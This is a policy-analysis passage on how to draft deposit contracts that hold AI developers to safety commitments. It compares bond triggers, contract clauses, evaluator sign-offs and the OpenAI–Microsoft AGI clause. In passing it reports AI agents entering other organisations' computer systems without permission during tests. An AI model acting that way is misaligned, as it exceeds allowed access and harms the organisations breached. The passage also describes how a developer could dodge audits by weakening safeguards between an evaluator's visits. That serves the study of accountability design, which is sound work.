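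GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets* reports that the Polish refiner PKN Orlen linked two bonds to its sustainability rating from an outside agency, and had to pay more interest on them. The agency uses judgment to set the rating, but anyone can check a published rating against the target. The article also reports that the Peruvian company San Miguel Industrias had published so little about its progress on a $380 million bond that the think tank put the chance of a penalty at 50-50.

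### What carries over to AI safety

The Enel case applies best to AI safety commitments, because a developer that drafted its own commitment would also choose the measure, the target, the test date and the penalty. It could use any of these choices to make the commitment look impressive but cost little to break. Hurricane bonds are more useful as a guide to measurement than to deterrence, since a trigger cannot affect the weather.

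The bond markets depend on independent measurements that AI safety mostly lacks. The National Hurricane Center tracks storms to warn the public, and would publish the same pressure readings without Jamaica's bond. An AI evaluator, however, usually needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. The closest equivalent would be a measurement that an outside body already makes for its own purposes, on the version of the model that customers use.

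Hurricanes also come often enough for modellers to estimate the chance of a payout and for governments to learn from the result. Two major storms tested Jamaica's trigger in sixteen months. Serious AI incidents have a shorter history, and a record from 2026 may be a poor guide to the models of 2028. A developer offered a deposit contract has no figure comparable to the 2.48% expected loss on Jamaica's bond. It would have to guess its expected loss, and a cautious developer would guess high and ask for a smaller deposit.

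In these markets, investors want the trigger to work. Enel's affected bonds rose by 0.59% on average against its other bonds after the miss, so investors had a financial reason to follow the company's emissions month by month. The Credit Suisse bondholders had billions of francs at stake in their dispute. The proposal for AI risk bonds also relies on investors to avoid weak targets, and investors in sustainability-linked bonds have shown some willingness to do so. Leung reports that European sales of such bonds fell for two years after their 2021 peak, while sales of green bonds, which must fund environmental projects, reached a record in 2023. Doubts about the targets probably contributed to the fall, although how much can't be determined from these figures.

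But the investors wanted the money, and Enel's bondholders earned more because the company polluted more than it had promised. Their incentive did no harm to the climate, because the bondholders had no say in how Enel ran its power plants. Such an incentive could matter in AI safety if the recipient of a deposit were also the developer's auditor, or a research group that advised it on safeguards. That recipient would gain $100 million from a failure it was supposed to help prevent.

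## Clauses that combine rules and standards

Ordinary commercial contracts, like bank bonds, mix rules and standards, often within a single clause. The drafter of a safety commitment can also use a rule for one promise and a standard for the next, or attach a standard to a rule where neither would work alone.

Scott and Triantis give loan agreements as an example. A lender can usually demand early repayment if the borrower misses a payment, stops insuring important assets or takes on new secured debt, all of which are fairly easy to check. Many agreements also let the lender demand early repayment if it believes in good faith that repayment is in doubt. This vaguer term covers what the list misses, since no list could include every way of endangering a loan and a borrower could work around the list. The parties keep the list as well because, with only the vague term, the lender might call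 in a sound loan just to lend the money elsewhere at a higher rate.

The list can also narrow the vague term, because courts tend to read a general phrase as covering only things of the same kind as the listed items. If a contract requires "adequate safeguards" and lists only filters and protections against theft, a developer could argue that the phrase doesn't cover agents that attack other companies during a test. Taco Bell's franchise agreement has wording meant to prevent such arguments. The franchisee promises its "best efforts" and then, "without limiting the generality of the foregoing", several more specific things. It must also attend training courses, keep set opening hours and stay out of similar businesses.

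### Choosing clause by clause

How provable a promise is depends partly on the work that goes into the contract. Erkal, Wu and Roe (2014), in *Strategic Incomplete Contracts*, describe a 2009 model by Kvaløy and Olsen in which one party can pay for preparations that improve the chance that an outsider can verify performance. Careful drafting is one such preparation. In the earlier example, a promise never to train on certain data had a deterrent of $9 million, because a breach led to forfeiture only 10% of the time. Suppose the parties spend $1 million on defining the data, specifying which logs the developer must keep and arranging access for an auditor. If this raises the chance of forfeiture to 40% after a breach, and to 2% for a developer that kept its promise, the deterrent rises to $38 million.

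Thomas (2023), in *Rational Contract Design*, argues that nobody can reliably weigh drafting costs against the expected cost of disputes, because at signing the parties don't know whether or when a dispute will arise or what it will cost. He proposes that each party instead ask itself six easier questions about one provision at a time.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would a vague term give you a strategic advantage? | Vague | Go to 2 |
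| 2. Would a precise term reveal confidential information or send a bad signal? | Vague | Go to 3 |
| 3. Would a precise term contain errors or gaps, or let the other side get around it? | Vague, with precise illustrations if the remaining answers lead to "precise" | Go to 4 |
| 4. Would a precise term cost much more to draft and negotiate? | Go to 5 | Precise |
| 5. Is the provision central to the deal? | Precise | Go to 6 |
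| 6. Is a dispute fairly likely? | Precise | Vague |

For a publication deadline, the recipient of the deposit would probably answer no to the first four questions and ask for a precise term. For a promise about safeguards, it would answer yes to the third question, since any list of safeguards would have gaps. That promise is also central to the deal, so the tree leads to a standard with precise illustrations.

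A developer that insists on the word "adequate" may expect to miss a precise target. Thomas gives the similar example of a service provider that plans to spend little on a project and would therefore rather promise "commercially reasonable efforts" than specific actions. But the developer may also have a good reason, since a public list of its protections could help attackers. If the parties put the list in a confidential schedule instead, journalists and competitors couldn't check it.

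Thomas tests the tree on common provisions, such as an executive's bonus, and compares the results with what lawyers usually recommend. This shows that the tree's answers match the usual advice, but not that the advice is good. Each side can also use the tree only to decide what to ask for. In the bonus example, the employer may want a standard with illustrations while the executive wants a formula, so they still have to bargain.

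### A standard with a minimum

One way to illustrate "adequate safeguards" is to list failures that always count as inadequate:

> The Developer shall maintain adequate safeguards on every model it offers to customers. Safeguards are not adequate if, for more than seven days in a row, the Developer offers a model that lacks the filters in Schedule B or that no outside tester has attacked in the past six months. Avoiding both failures does not by itself make safeguards adequate.

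The minimum makes the worst cases easy to prove, and the standard still covers the rest. In the original example, a developer lost its $100 million with a probability of 0.6 if its safeguards were poor and 0.3 if they were good. Suppose the clause raises the first probability to 0.95 for a developer that falls below the minimum. The deterrent against falling below it rises from $30 million to $65 million, which is enough to stop a company that could save $50 million by doing so.

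The adjudicator may wrongly treat the minimum as the whole duty, despite the clause's last sentence. An adjudicator who is unsure what "adequate" means may be reluctant to punish a developer that has done everything on the list. If this reduces the chance of forfeiture for a developer that does only the minimum from 0.6 to 0.4, the deterrent against doing only the minimum falls from $30 million to $10 million.

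### A rule with an anti-evasion clause

Where a rule works well in ordinary cases but is easy to dodge, the drafter can keep the rule and add a general ban on dodging it:

> The Developer shall publish a new risk assessment before it offers any service that scores at least ten points higher on the Named Benchmark than the last service it assessed. If the Developer takes a step mainly to avoid this duty, the Adjudicator shall apply the duty as if the Developer had not taken that step.

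Usually, the parties only need to compare two scores. The second sentence matters if the developer launches a service with a restriction that limits its gain to nine points, then removes the restriction a week later. That sentence adds no extra penalty, so a developer that misjudges the clause loses only what it would have lost under the rule itself.

The weak point is the word "mainly", because most business decisions have several purposes and the evidence of a developer's purpose is inside the company. When Google updated Deep Think without publishing a new assessment, it said the mode ran on an older model. A claimant would have had to show that Google used the older model to avoid an assessment, and nothing public suggests that this was its reason.

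The contract can make such cases easier by changing who has to prove what. Scott and Triantis imagine a fast-food franchisee who has promised not to harm the chain's reputation. He coaches children's baseball but is also known to drink heavily. Nobody disputes either fact, so the court must decide which matters more, and whoever bears the burden of proof, normally the party alleging the breach, is at a disadvantage. A safety contract could instead require the developer to prove an ordinary business reason whenever it removes a restriction within 30 days of launch. Scott and Triantis found many contracts that allocate the burden of proof. They believe courts would enforce reasonable terms of this kind, although they found no direct legal authority.

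### A missing signature

The Taco Bell agreement suggests another device. The franchisee pays a fee of 5.5% of its sales and must deliver an annual report with a signed opinion from a certified public accountant. Taco Bell may inspect the books itself, but it can tell whether the opinion has arrived without doing so. A safety contract could use an evaluator's opinion in the same way:

> By 31 March and 30 September each year, the Developer shall deliver to the Bank a statement signed by the Evaluator that, in the Evaluator's opinion, the safeguards on every model offered to customers were adequate on a date within the previous thirty days. A statement with exceptions does not count. If the Bank has not received the statement by the deadline, it shall pay $30 million to the Recipient.

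A clause can make the developer forfeit the money unless it gets a signed document recording the required judgment, which a bank clerk can check. Under an ordinary safeguards clause, somebody has to suspect a breach, find evidence and pay for a lawsuit. The signature requirement works even if the recipient knows nothing about AI and has no money for lawyers.

But even if the bank does its job perfectly, the deterrent depends on how well the evaluator distinguishes poor safeguards from good ones. Suppose the evaluator refuses to sign for 70% of developers with poor safeguards and 5% of those with good ones. The deterrent from the $30 million is then $19.5 million. If the evaluator gets most of its income from the developer and refuses only 10% of those with poor safeguards, and still 5% of those with good ones, the deterrent is $1.5 million.

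An evaluator can also be too strict, or use its power over $30 million to demand higher fees. The contract can limit both risks by fixing the fee in advance and requiring published reasons for a refusal. It could also let a second evaluator sign if the first refuses, but then a developer with poor safeguards has to fool only one of them. If each would wrongly sign 30% of the time, independently of the other, the developer would get a signature 51% of the time.

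Some evaluators may refuse to call anything "adequate" because they fear being blamed later. They might be more willing to sign a narrower statement, such as that they attacked the model for 200 hours and found no serious weakness that the developer had left unrepaired for more than 30 days. This statement is easier to defend but gives less information about whether the model is safe.

### A limit that a panel can move

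A numerical limit gives the developer a clear target but may not stay useful for the whole term. The parties can let experts adjust it within a range:

> The Developer shall not release a model that answers more than 5% of the questions in the Restricted Set. Every six months, the Panel may raise or lower this limit by one percentage point, but not above 8% or below 2%. It may also replace questions that are faulty or widely known. A change applies only to models released at least sixty days after the Panel publishes it.

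The developer always knows which figure applies to its next release, and neither side can lose the deposit over a sudden change of mind. The panel also has the kind of permission the court lacked in *Eastern Air Lines v. Gulf Oil*, when the published oil price stopped following the market.

The restrictions on the panel can cause problems. During a two-year deposit, it could make changes after six, twelve and eighteen months, so it could lower the limit no further than 2%. Somebody might publish an attack in the second month that makes the test irrelevant, months before the panel can change anything. Replacing questions also changes what the percentage means. If an unchanged model answers 4% of the old questions and 7% of the new ones, it goes from passing to failing. The panel could measure the difference by running the same models on both sets, but a one-point adjustment wouldn't be enough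 to correct it. And a developer that expects a stricter limit has sixty days to release its next model under the old one.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

OpenAI and Microsoft tried several of these approaches to deciding whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI) before they dropped the question. AGI is usually understood as AI that can match or surpass people at many kinds of task, and for years Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had achieved it. Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* reports that only OpenAI's board could declare AGI, and that this could have cut Microsoft off from future models. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a judgment made by its own board.

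In his history of the clause, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a report about documents OpenAI had given to investors, which referred to the roughly $100 billion in total profits that investors including Microsoft were entitled to. Willison asks whether AGI now meant any system capable of generating that much profit. Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but as a trigger it has a lot of basis risk, because a company could earn $100 billion from a system that does one valuable thing very well. If the system only has to be capable of earning the money, someone also has to forecast whether it will.

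In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). They also extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, so less depended on the panel's decision.

The panel would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, which made sense if the worry was that OpenAI would do so too early. But a developer that had put down a safety deposit would lose money by declaring that its safeguards had failed, so a panel that waited for that declaration might never meet.

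The companies dropped the clause in April 2026. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the new agreement has no panel and does not require OpenAI to announce AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032 however far the technology advances, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap.

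OpenAI and Microsoft both said that the new terms were clearer and more predictable. This is only weak evidence that the old clause was unworkable, because the immediate reason for renegotiating was reportedly OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon. The companies were also bargaining over money and access to technology, so they could replace the AGI condition with dates. A safety contract couldn't protect people if it replaced "while the safeguards are adequate" with "until 2032".

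### Exact figures inside a forecast

A federal bill that Anthropic proposed, reported in October 2026, includes exact harm figures in a forecast of risk that a judge would have to assess. California's definition of catastrophic risk is similar because its figures of 50 people and $1 billion describe the harm an incident could cause.

A contract might forbid a developer to release a model that creates a "material risk" of killing more than 50 people in one incident. An incident likely to kill at most a dozen people clearly doesn't count, but the clause leaves undefined how probable the larger incident must be. Honest experts might also disagree about that probability for the same model, with one estimating 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000. Replacing "material" with "greater than 1 in 1,000" would make the clause precise, but the claimant still couldn't prove which expert was right.

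The figures are more useful when a clause applies to harm that has already happened, because investigators can count the victims even if they disagree about whether the model was responsible. A forfeitable commitment should usually take effect much earlier, so drafters would do better to attach exact figures to smaller events, such as a break-in or a failed test.

### When to leave checkable terms out

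All four devices add checkable terms to a promise that is hard to verify. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argue that this can be a mistake, because once some aspects of performance are unverifiable, it is often best to leave other, verifiable aspects unspecified. One reason, Rasmusen explains, is that a party vulnerable to the other's opportunism may need to keep something out of the contract to use as a threat.

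A hospital group that buys access to an AI model could agree to pay for 10,000 users for two years, which would be easy to verify. But the group would still have to pay if its staff noticed the safeguards getting worse in ways they couldn't prove to a court. If the contract left the number of users open, the developer would know that the group could respond by buying less access the next quarter.

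Erkal and colleagues tested the idea in experiments with 170 people at Purdue University. Each buyer offered a seller a contract for a good with a quality from 1 to 15. Higher quality was worth more to the buyer but cost the seller more, and the pair's combined earnings were highest, at 72 points, when quality was 12. In some sessions the computer could enforce any quality. In others it could enforce only 1 or 5, much as an inspector might be able to detect a defective product but not grade the good ones. A quality of 5 earned the pair 47.5 points.

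Buyers could always choose a contract that left quality unenforced, and promise a bonus they didn't have to pay. After each trade, the buyer and seller had either an 80% or a 50% chance of trading with each other again.

| Quality the computer could enforce | Chance of trading again | Share of offers that used enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 80% | 81% |
| Only 1 or 5 | 50% | 54% |
| Only 1 or 5 | 80% | 35% |

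When the computer could enforce any quality, contracts that used enforcement produced an average quality of 11.7, very close to the best possible. When it could enforce only 1 or 5 and the pair had an 80% chance of trading again, most buyers left quality unenforced, even though enforcing a quality of 5 was free. Quality averaged 7.0 without enforcement and 4.9 with it, although 15% of sellers in unenforced trades delivered the minimum of 1. When the chance of trading again was only 50%, 34.5% of unenforced trades produced the minimum, and average quality was about the same with or without enforcement.

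The results support Bernheim and Whinston, but only where the relationship is likely to last. Buyers in the experiment also saw exactly what quality they had received, information that most people affected by AI lack. A research fund that would receive a forfeited deposit can't see a developer's safeguards, and it can't threaten to buy less because it doesn't buy anything. A large customer or an insurer is much better placed to use informal pressure, although it will mainly protect itself.

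Erkal and colleagues also imagine a case in which slightly better enforcement leads parties to abandon an informal arrangement that worked better. Their experiment doesn't test this, but it could happen with AI safeguards if customers stopped asking difficult questions once a developer met a contractual minimum. The deposit contract should therefore leave customers free to cut their orders or refuse to renew, even if the developer satisfies every clause.

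### The $100 million clause redrafted

The original promise was that "the developer will maintain adequate safeguards", with the whole $100 million at stake on that one phrase. A version that uses all four devices might read:

> The Developer shall maintain adequate safeguards against misuse of its models and harmful actions by them. It loses part of the Deposit as follows, and the total loss under each clause cannot exceed the largest sum stated in it.
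>
> 1. It loses $500,000 for each day that its Frontier Risk Report is late, up to $10 million.
> 2. It loses $25 million if, for more than seven days in a row, it offers a model without a protection listed in Schedule B, or if it releases a model that exceeds the Panel's limit at the time.
> 3. It loses $30 million if the Bank has not received the Evaluator's signed statement by 31 March or 30 September.
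> 4. It loses $15 million if one of its models enters another organisation's computer systems without permission. If the Developer reports the entry to that organisation within fifteen days of discovering it, the loss for that entry is $5 million.
> 5. It loses $20 million if the Adjudicator finds that its safeguards were inadequate in any other way, and that it failed to correct the weakness within thirty days of learning of it.
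>
> Compliance with clauses 1 to 4 does not show compliance with clause 5. If the Developer takes a step mainly to avoid a clause, the Adjudicator shall apply the clause as if the Developer had not taken that step.

The fifth clause covers only what the Developer does after it learns of a weakness, so the Developer isn't penalized for failing to predict new attacks. The amounts are a matter of judgment. The report has the smallest share because a late document rarely endangers anyone. The signed statement has the largest because it covers safeguards directly and doesn't need a lawsuit.

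The invented probabilities below illustrate what the split might achieve. "Bare minimum" describes a developer that has the Schedule B protections, stays within the Panel's limit and does little else.

| Chance of losing the full sum | Sum | Good safeguards | Bare minimum | Poor safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Late report | $10 million | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2. Missing protection or exceeded limit | $25 million | 2% | 2% | 80% |
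| 3. No signed statement | $30 million | 5% | 50% | 70% |
| 4. Break-in | $15 million | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 5. Other inadequate safeguards | $20 million | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Expected loss | | $9.6 million | $28.6 million | $56.1 million |

A developer with poor safeguards expects to lose $56.1 million and a careful one $9.6 million, so the deterrent against poor safeguards is $46.5 million, up from $30 million under the original clause. The careful developer's expected loss also falls from $30 million to $9.6 million, which should make it more willing to sign.

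The redraft is no better at deterring a developer from doing the bare minimum. The deterrent is $19 million, compared with $20 million if the whole deposit depended on an adjudicator with the same odds as in the fifth clause. A larger deposit would strengthen the deterrent, and the careful developer could accept one more easily because its expected loss is lower under the redraft. If the deposit were $300 million, with each sum tripled, the careful developer would expect to lose $28.8 million, slightly less than under the original clause, and the deterrent would be $57 million.

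Much of the deterrent depends on the evaluator. If the evaluator refused to sign only 5% of the time, regardless of how good the safeguards were, the deterrent against doing the bare minimum would drop from $19 million to $5.5 million in the $100 million version.

The next table applies the redraft to some particular failures.

| Failure | Clause that applies | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The risk report is a month late | 1 | The developer loses $10 million |
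| The developer switches off a filter for two weeks to save money | 2 | It loses $25 million if an outsider tests the filter in time |
| It releases a model over the Panel's limit through a subsidiary | 2, with the anti-evasion sentence | It loses $25 million if the adjudicator accepts that avoidance was the main purpose |
| It leaves a known method of attack unrepaired for four months | 3 or 5 | The evaluator may refuse to sign, or a claimant may sue |
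| Its agents break into another company during a test | 4 | It loses $5 million if it reports the break-in promptly |
| It secretly trains on dangerous data | Possibly 5 | Nothing happens unless an employee talks or an auditor finds out |
| It weakens its safeguards after the evaluator leaves and restores them before the next visit | Possibly 5 | It probably keeps the money |

The break-in at Hugging Face would have fallen under the fourth clause. OpenAI would have lost only $5 million if it had given prompt notice. Anthropic would have lost $15 million for breaching three organisations, even if it had reported each breach on time.

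The fifth clause would cover some harms that nobody foresaw, but only if the developer knew about the weakness and failed to fix it, and only if somebody could afford to bring a claim. At 4% interest, the deposit would earn about $4 million a year, which could pay for the evaluator and perhaps an investigation.

A developer could still choose to give up the deposit if it would lose far more than $100 million by keeping its promise, as Anthropic might have by pausing.
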